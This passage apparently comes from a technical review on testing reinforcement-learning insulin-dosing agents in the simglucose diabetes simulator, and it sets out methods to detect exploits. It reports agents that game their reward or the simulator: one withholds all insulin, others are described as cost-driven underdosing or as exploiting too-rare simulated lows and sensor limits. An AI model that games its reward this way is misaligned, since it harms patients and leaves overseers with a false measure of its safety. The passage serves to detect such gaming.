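### Separating a wrong reward from poor generalization

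The most useful test is to retrain the agent on the true reward, with the same training patients, network and amount of training, and evaluate both agents on the same held-out patients. If the new agent does well, the proxy reward caused the original agent's poor results. If it does about as badly as the original, the proxy is probably not the main problem.

A third agent, trained on the true reward on the held-out patients themselves, shows how well those patients can do. Let $\rho_{proxy}$, $\rho_{true}$ and $\rho_{own}$ be the three agents' average risks on the held-out patients. Then

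$$\rho_{proxy} - \rho_{own} = (\rho_{proxy} - \rho_{true}) + (\rho_{true} - \rho_{own})$$

The first bracket is the loss from the wrong reward, and the second is the loss from training on other patients. These invented results show how the same poor score can have opposite causes:

| Agent | Risk if the reward is the problem | Risk if generalization is the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy, other patients | 14 | 14 |
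| Trained on the true reward, other patients | 6 | 13 |
| Trained on the true reward, held-out patients | 5 | 5 |

The wrong reward accounts for eight of the nine points of excess risk in the middle column and one point in the last column.

The test assumes that the agents trained on the true reward learned properly. Fox and colleagues describe one that did not. Their agent for adolescent#002 learned to give no insulin, and the patient had high glucose 97% of the time. Adolescent#002 is the only virtual patient who stays below 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without insulin, so giving none avoided the huge termination penalty, and the agent stopped exploring before it found a better policy. Starting from another patient's network cut the time with high glucose to 39.2%. The failure was not poor generalization, since the agent was trained on the same patient, or a wrong reward in the usual sense,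 since a better policy would have earned more.

The true reward can be a poor training signal. In the Tromsø experiment, training on squared distance from a target kept glucose in range for longer than training on time in range itself. An experimenter should therefore train the true-reward agent with several seeds and check its score on its training patients before concluding anything from its score on new ones.

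The two losses can also interact. A proxy reward may do no harm in the training patients but a lot of harm in others, so it helps to calculate both bracketed terms separately for each patient.

### Which patients the reward-hacking experiments used

Pan and colleagues don't name their virtual patient, and Laidlaw and colleagues report their main glucose results as one total per agent, not by patient. Anyone repeating these experiments should look up the patient's name in the code and publish it. Without a test on other patients, the results support conclusions only about the patients the agents trained on.

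The choice of patient could change the result. An agent trained to minimize treatment cost gains by cutting insulin. If the upper glucose limit is 1,000 mg/dL, as in the original environment, the agent could give adolescent#002 no insulin for ten days without ending the run. It would have to give any other patient some insulin to avoid the termination penalty.

The incentive to underdose also varies with the patient's size. At 32 cents a unit, reducing every dose by 10% saves $1.61 a day in adult#001 but only 56 cents in child#001, while the charge for each low reading is the same. An agent trained on cost therefore has less to gain from underdosing the child. It is not known whether the agent would treat the child better, but a rerun on all 30 patients could answer that.

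### What to report

Averages can hide the patients who fare worst. Hettiarachchi and colleagues report slightly higher time in range for adolescents treated by soft actor-critic (65.6%) than for those treated by their own algorithm (64.3%). But 82% of the soft actor-critic runs ended in failure, with glucose outside the range of 39 to 600 mg/dL, compared with 1.5% for their algorithm.

A median can also hide poor results for individual patients. Fox and colleagues report a median risk of 6.50 across 30 patients, which does not show how badly their agent treated adolescent#002, so they point that out separately.

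The main table should give each patient's true reward, time below 70 mg/dL, time above 180 mg/dL and failure rate, and identify the patient with the worst results. Hettiarachchi and colleagues come close to this, running 1,500 one-day tests per patient and naming the easiest and hardest patients to control.

An evaluation should also report results from different training seeds, including the bad ones. When Fox and colleagues kept only the best of three training runs for each patient, chosen on validation data, the failure rate fell from 0.07% to zero. Selecting the best run is a sensible way to pick a controller for use, but the 0.07% rate is a better guide to how reliable the training method is.

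With only 30 patients, the result of a single split depends too much on which patients are held out. An experimenter can divide the patients into five groups of six, with two from each age group in every group. The controller is trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and the process is repeated from scratch until each group has been held out once. This takes five times as much training, but it tests every patient on a controller that was not trained on that patient. Experimenters should label each result with the patient's name exactly as it appears in the simulator, because some papers number patients from 0 and others from 1.

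## Checking whether a controller exploits the simulator

A controller can get a high true reward in simulation and still be dangerous, because the experimenter computes that reward from simulated glucose. If the virtual patient recovers from an overdose that would put a real patient in hospital, any reward computed from the simulation will penalize the overdose only lightly. Retraining on a better reward can't fix this, since the error is in the simulator's equations. Tests on held-out virtual patients can also miss the error, because all 30 simglucose patients share those equations.

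An experimenter can detect a misspecified reward using only the simulator, by checking whether the true reward falls as the proxy rises. Detecting errors in the simulator itself requires comparing it with real glucose records, a different model or people.

### Too few lows in the 2008 model

The best-documented gap between the simulator and real patients is in how often glucose runs low. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that patients in closed-loop trials had lows much more often than the virtual patients in the 2008 version of UVA/Padova. This mismatch led to the 2013 revision, but simglucose still implements the 2008 version.

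The 2014 study measured the gap in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes. Each ate a dinner with about 71 grams of carbohydrate and a breakfast with about 53 on two occasions, once with a closed-loop controller and once without, which gave 96 glucose records. Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, gives the method and results in full. For each record, the researchers gave 100 virtual adults the same meal and insulin as the real patient, then picked the virtual adult with the highest value of

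$$FIT = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (G_k^{real} - G_k^{sim})^2}{\sum_k (G_k^{real} - \bar G^{real})^2}}$$

A perfect copy of the real glucose scores 1, and a flat line at the patient's average scores 0. Each point of the best match was then graded by whether its errors in level and rate of change would matter clinically.

| | Real patients | 2013 version | 2008 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 156.9 | 157.3 | 155.9 |
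| Time above 180 mg/dL (%) | 33.9 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL (%) | 4.0 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Number of low episodes | 37 | 32 | 19 |
| Clinically acceptable match during lows (%) | | 86.4 | 40.7 |

The 2008 version of the simulator produced about half as many low-glucose episodes as the real patients had, but checking only mean glucose or time above 180 mg/dL would not have revealed this. The 2013 version nearly matched the number of episodes but overstated the time spent low, which is the safer error when testing a controller.

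The method favors the simulator because it matches each record with the best of 100 virtual adults, but the 2008 version still did badly on low glucose. The chosen virtual adult often differed from the real patient in other ways. Its carbohydrate ratio was off by 67% on average, and no single virtual adult could match both dinner and breakfast for the same person.

An agent could exploit the gap by giving more insulin than a real patient could tolerate. A rough correction is to multiply simulated time below 70 mg/dL by 1.6, the ratio of 4.0 to 2.5 in the table. This raises time below range from 3.2% to 5.2% for the PID controller with mealtime doses that Fox and colleagues tested, above the recommended maximum of 4%, but from 0.7% to only 1.2% for their learned agent without meal information. The correction is based on single meals in adults, so it may not hold for ten-day runs or for children.

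The gap also affects how to interpret the 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk of hypoglycemia. Simglucose may understate the hypoglycemia that extra insulin causes, so some of that benefit might not appear in real patients.

### Other gaps an agent could use

RL4BG lets a run continue until glucose falls below 10 mg/dL. Dalla Man and colleagues checked the 2013 revision's stronger insulin effect against an experiment that lowered patients' glucose only to 50 mg/dL. When an agent takes a virtual patient down to 20 mg/dL and back up, the simulator calculates the recovery with equations applied far outside the tested range. The agent still receives the reward for the good readings that follow.

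Some virtual patients may be implausible. Dalla Man and colleagues acknowledge that the random procedure behind the 2008 patients could produce parameters that no real body would have. For the 2013 version, they kept only patients whose glucose would settle above 300 mg/dL without insulin and discarded extreme combinations of parameters. Simglucose's patients predate this screening. If a patient needs unrealistically little insulin, an agent can withhold it with little penalty. It is therefore worth running every patient for several days without insulin to see where glucose settles.

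The sensor reports only values between 40 and 400 mg/dL, so the true reward, like the training reward, can understate harm if it is computed from sensor readings. A patient at 900 mg/dL has a Magni risk of 153, but a reading of 400 gives a risk of only 50, so an experimenter who uses readings misses two-thirds of the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues seem to have avoided this mistake, because the average risk inferred for their unrestrained agent is about 104, and readings between 40 and 400 can produce a risk of at most 75 (or 84 with the larger multiplier).

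Regular meals let an agent learn the schedule. Fox and colleagues measured the effect with a virtual adult who ate the same meals every day, changing only how much the mealtimes varied. When the standard deviation of the mealtimes shrank from ten hours to six minutes, average risk fell from 9.65 to 8.54 under a PID controller and from 8.40 to 6.42 under the learned agent. A PID controller can't learn a schedule, so it presumably improved because meals no longer came close together. The agent's extra improvement of about 0.9 points probably came from anticipating meals. Fox and colleagues count this as an advantage of learning, and it would be for a person with regular habits. But insulin given in anticipation of lunch could cause low blood glucose in a person who skips it.

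Other simplifications in the simulator make the task easier. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* notes that the original simglucose began every run at 150 mg/dL, which lets an agent memorize its opening doses. The researchers randomized the start between 150 and 195 mg/dL, but they also removed the sensor noise. With exact readings, an agent can respond to every small rise without the risk of reacting to noise. *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same modified simulator to train agents, so an unrealistic setting can pass from one paper to the next.

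Simglucose also doesn't simulate exercise, illness or stress. Exercise tends to lower glucose, while illness and stress tend to raise it. Visentin had to remove the exercise periods from real patients' records before fitting the UVA/Padova model to them. Without exercise in training, an agent doesn't learn to leave a margin for an unplanned bicycle ride and may hold glucose close to 70 mg/dL all afternoon. It also gets no training on patients with a fever whose usual dose is no longer enough.

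An agent would gain the largest advantage if the patient's internal state leaked into its observations. Fox and colleagues deliberately gave one agent this state to see how well a policy could do if it didn't have to infer anything. Its median risk was 3.58, compared with 6.50 for the agent that saw only sensor readings and past doses. A leak could therefore cut an ordinary agent's risk score by almost half.

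### Documented and possible exploits

Clear published cases of an insulin agent scoring well because of a simulator error are hard to find. The documented failures are related but different.

The reward and the stopping rule can together give a controller an incentive to end a run early and escape further penalties. A controller can also adapt to the particular random numbers that set the meals and sensor noise. Fox and colleagues trained agents for seven difficult patients, either with a new random sequence at every restart or with the same one each time. Catastrophic failures, in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, occurred in 0.15% of test runs for agents trained on new sequences and 2.05% for those trained on the repeated one. Most of the failures involved a single patient, adult#009. The agents trained on the repeated sequence had apparently adapted to its particular meals and noise, and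 the test exposed this because it used new ones.

The agent that gave adolescent#002 no insulin and the unrestrained agent of Laidlaw and colleagues relied on a simulated patient that can't develop ketoacidosis. But both scored badly on glucose risk, so this gap in the simulator didn't make either look good.

The other exploits are possible, but no one has demonstrated them. For example, a controller could overdose insulin in a simulator that produces too few lows, dose close to the limit because simulated patients never exercise, or let glucose run beyond the sensor's range. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because most papers test controllers on the same simulator used to train them, where such an exploit looks like good performance.

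The public record of Xie's simglucose project doesn't show whether any agent took advantage of an error either. By one count, its issue tracker had 42 issues, only two of them labeled "bug". The release notes list fixes to random seeds in 2021 and to a compatibility problem in the risk calculation in 2023, so experimenters should report which version they installed.

### How short tests hide failures

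Ordinary testing habits can make an unsafe agent look safe. Almost half of Fox and colleagues' test runs initially ended in catastrophic failure. When they chose the saved policy with the lowest average risk on separate validation runs, nearly a fifth of test runs still failed. The rate fell to 0.07% when they first discarded every policy that had let validation glucose drop below 30 mg/dL.

Average risk is a poor filter because a policy could nearly kill the patient once and still have the best average. An hour at 20 mg/dL produces 12 readings with a Magni risk of 188 each. Over the 2,880 readings in ten days, they raise the average by less than 0.8 points, about a third of the gap between the learned agent and the PID controller.

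The number of test runs matters just as much. The 12 failure-free years of testing that Fox and colleagues report for their fine-tuned agents consisted of only 450 runs, while the full test found 20 failures in 9,000 runs, or 0.22%. If failures struck at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 450 runs would be

$$(1 - 0.0022)^{450} \approx 0.37$$

After $n$ independent runs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 450 runs, that is 0.67%, three times the rate that the full test found. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and may take more because failures cluster in a few patients.

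Fox and colleagues also recommend long runs. When they shortened the test runs from ten days to three, they saw only five failures, a rate of 0.05% per run. But the long runs had one failure per 4,500 days and the short ones had one per 5,400, so most of the difference probably comes from the amount of time tested. Reporting failures per simulated year would make such results easier to compare.

### A procedure for finding exploits

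The easiest check is to look at individual runs, starting with those that have the highest true reward, since an exploit should raise the score. A plot of each run should show exact glucose, insulin and meals together. Warning signs include a recovery from below 50 mg/dL without food, hours above 400 mg/dL, and a large insulin dose before the sensor reading starts to rise.

Fast dosing after meals is weak evidence that a controller exploits the simulator. Fox and colleagues' learned agent gave 54.7% of the day's insulin in the hour after meals without being told about them, compared with 48.5% for a policy that imitates careful manual dosing and was given meal information. The agent may have inferred meals quickly from rising glucose, or meal information may have leaked to it. If doses regularly come before any change in the readings, a leak or a memorized schedule is more likely.

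The next check is to test the same fixed policy under different conditions. The experimenter can move meals by several hours, skip some, double others, vary the starting glucose, and switch to a sensor with different noise. Harder conditions make every controller perform worse, so the experimenter should also test a well-tuned PID controller under the same conditions. If the agent's risk rises much more than the PID controller's, the agent was probably relying on something specific to its training conditions.

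Comparison with a simple controller can also expose the simulator's own faults. In tests by Fox and colleagues, the hand-dosing policy had a catastrophic failure, with glucose falling to 5 mg/dL, in 0.26% of ten-day runs, or about once every ten and a half years. People who dose this carefully do not fall that low once a decade, largely because they eat when they feel low and the virtual patients never do. An agent's failure rate is therefore more informative when compared with the simple controller's rate. Even a PID controller can overfit the simulator if it is tuned on it, as Fox and colleagues did for each patient, but it has only a few settings to adjust and so can overfit much less than a neural network.

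The experimenter should then rerun both controllers on a different physiological model, such as one based on Hovorka's equations. In simglucose, the learned agent beat the PID controller by 2.36 points of median risk. If that lead vanishes on the second model, it may have depended on simglucose. The lead may also vanish because the new patients need different amounts of insulin, so the experimenter has to rescale both controllers' doses first. Retraining the agent on the second model would instead test whether the training method works there.

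A controller can also be tested on models fitted to real people. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) combines physiological equations with neural networks and tests 394 digital twins, each a model of one real patient. Average time in range was 75.1% in the twins and 74.4% in the patients, and time below 70 mg/dL was 2.5% and 3.0%, respectively. The twins varied more than the patients, with a standard deviation for time in range of 21.2 points compared with 15.4. Agreement on average also doesn't show how a twin would respond to doses its patient never received, which a learned agent may give.

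### Replay on real patient data

Recorded data from real patients reflect the exercise, illness and unusual meals that simglucose lacks. Screven and colleagues used such data in two ways to check the new version of Trio's dosing algorithm.

The first was shadow execution, in which the new version ran alongside the old one on real users' devices without influencing any dose. The two versions' dosing functions gave different results in 0.07% of 736,480 calls from eight users. The comparison was good at finding software errors, including a bug that dropped some pump records and accounted for 99.7% of the differences in calculated active insulin. Running a learned controller in the same way could show doctors what doses it would have given in situations absent from its training, but not how those doses would have affected the users.

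The second method, replay, estimates what would have happened. It first works out how much glucose must have come from everything except insulin:

$$\text{added glucose} = \Delta G + a \times S$$

Here $\Delta G$ is the recorded change in glucose over one step, $a$ is the insulin that acted during the step, and $S$ is the fall in glucose per unit of insulin. The replay keeps the added glucose and substitutes the new controller's insulin. Suppose glucose rose by 10 mg/dL while 0.1 units acted, and $S$ is 40 mg/dL per unit. The added glucose is 10 + 4 = 14 mg/dL. If 0.2 units had acted instead, glucose would have risen by 14 − 8 = 6 mg/dL.

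The weak point is $S$, which comes from the user's own pump settings. If one unit really lowers this patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL, the correct rise is 4 mg/dL, not 6. The error in each step is

$$(S_{true} - S_{assumed}) \times (a_{new} - a_{old})$$

or 2 mg/dL here, which adds up to 24 mg/dL over an hour of five-minute steps. The error is close to zero when two controllers give nearly the same doses, so the method suits a software update. It grows with the difference in doses, so it is least reliable for an agent that has learned to treat patients in an unusual way. Screven and colleagues accordingly use replay to compare versions and not to predict a person's actual glucose.

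*DiabAgent* describes a plan, not yet carried out, to rebuild a simulator for each patient from sensor and device records and test it on records held back for that purpose.

### Trials in people

A human trial is the strongest check on a simulator, because a real body has no modeling errors to exploit. Researchers have tested insulin doses chosen by reinforcement learning in people, but the trials were small and had no control group.

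*Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises* (Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues, 2024) reports a 16-week study of 15 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected their insulin. A reinforcement learning system personalized their doses for high-fat meals, which need more insulin, and for meals before exercise, which need less. Simglucose represents neither situation. Time with glucose below 70 mg/dL fell from 5.3% to 1.8% after high-fat meals and from 5.3% to 1.4% after meals followed by exercise. Glucose also rose less after high-fat meals. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra attention that people in a trial pay to their diabetes.

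*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that treated 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes for five days. The agent learned from a patient model built from the records of 12,981 inpatients, and it also learned to imitate doctors' doses. Before the trial, experts compared its recommendations with doctors' on past cases, and specialists then reviewed its recommendations at the bedside for 20 patients. During the trial, time in range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, while time below 70 mg/dL barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%). Doctors could overrule the recommendations and accepted 90.2% of them, so the result reflects both the system and its supervisors. Hospital meals and close supervision probably also helped.

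Neither trial let an agent run an insulin pump by itself. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) searched for randomized trials up to July 2026 and found seven. The review doesn't identify any of the systems as reinforcement learning. AIDANET came closest to a learned closed-loop controller. Six adults used it for a week without having to announce meals, and their time in range was 67.7%, with 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL. But AIDANET's neural network copies the doses of an existing MPC controller and was not trained to maximize reward in a simulator, so these results are little evidence that agents trained that way are safe.

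Randomized evidence is stronger for other kinds of dosing software. *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* reports a randomized trial in which 84 adults with type 1 diabetes used either a system that adjusted their injected doses every week or an ordinary dose calculator. After 12 weeks, HbA1c had fallen by 0.40 percentage points more with the adaptive system. A learned pump controller would need a trial at least this rigorous before anyone could claim that its advantage in simulation carries over to patients.

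Even a trial of that size would be too short to rule out rare catastrophic failures. If half of the 84 adults used the adaptive system for the full 12 weeks, they contributed about 3,500 days of treatment. The trial by Jafar and colleagues had about 1,700 days, and the one by Wang and colleagues had 80. The fine-tuned agents of Fox and colleagues failed catastrophically about once in 4,500 simulated days, so a controller with the same failure rate could easily complete any of these trials without a catastrophic failure.
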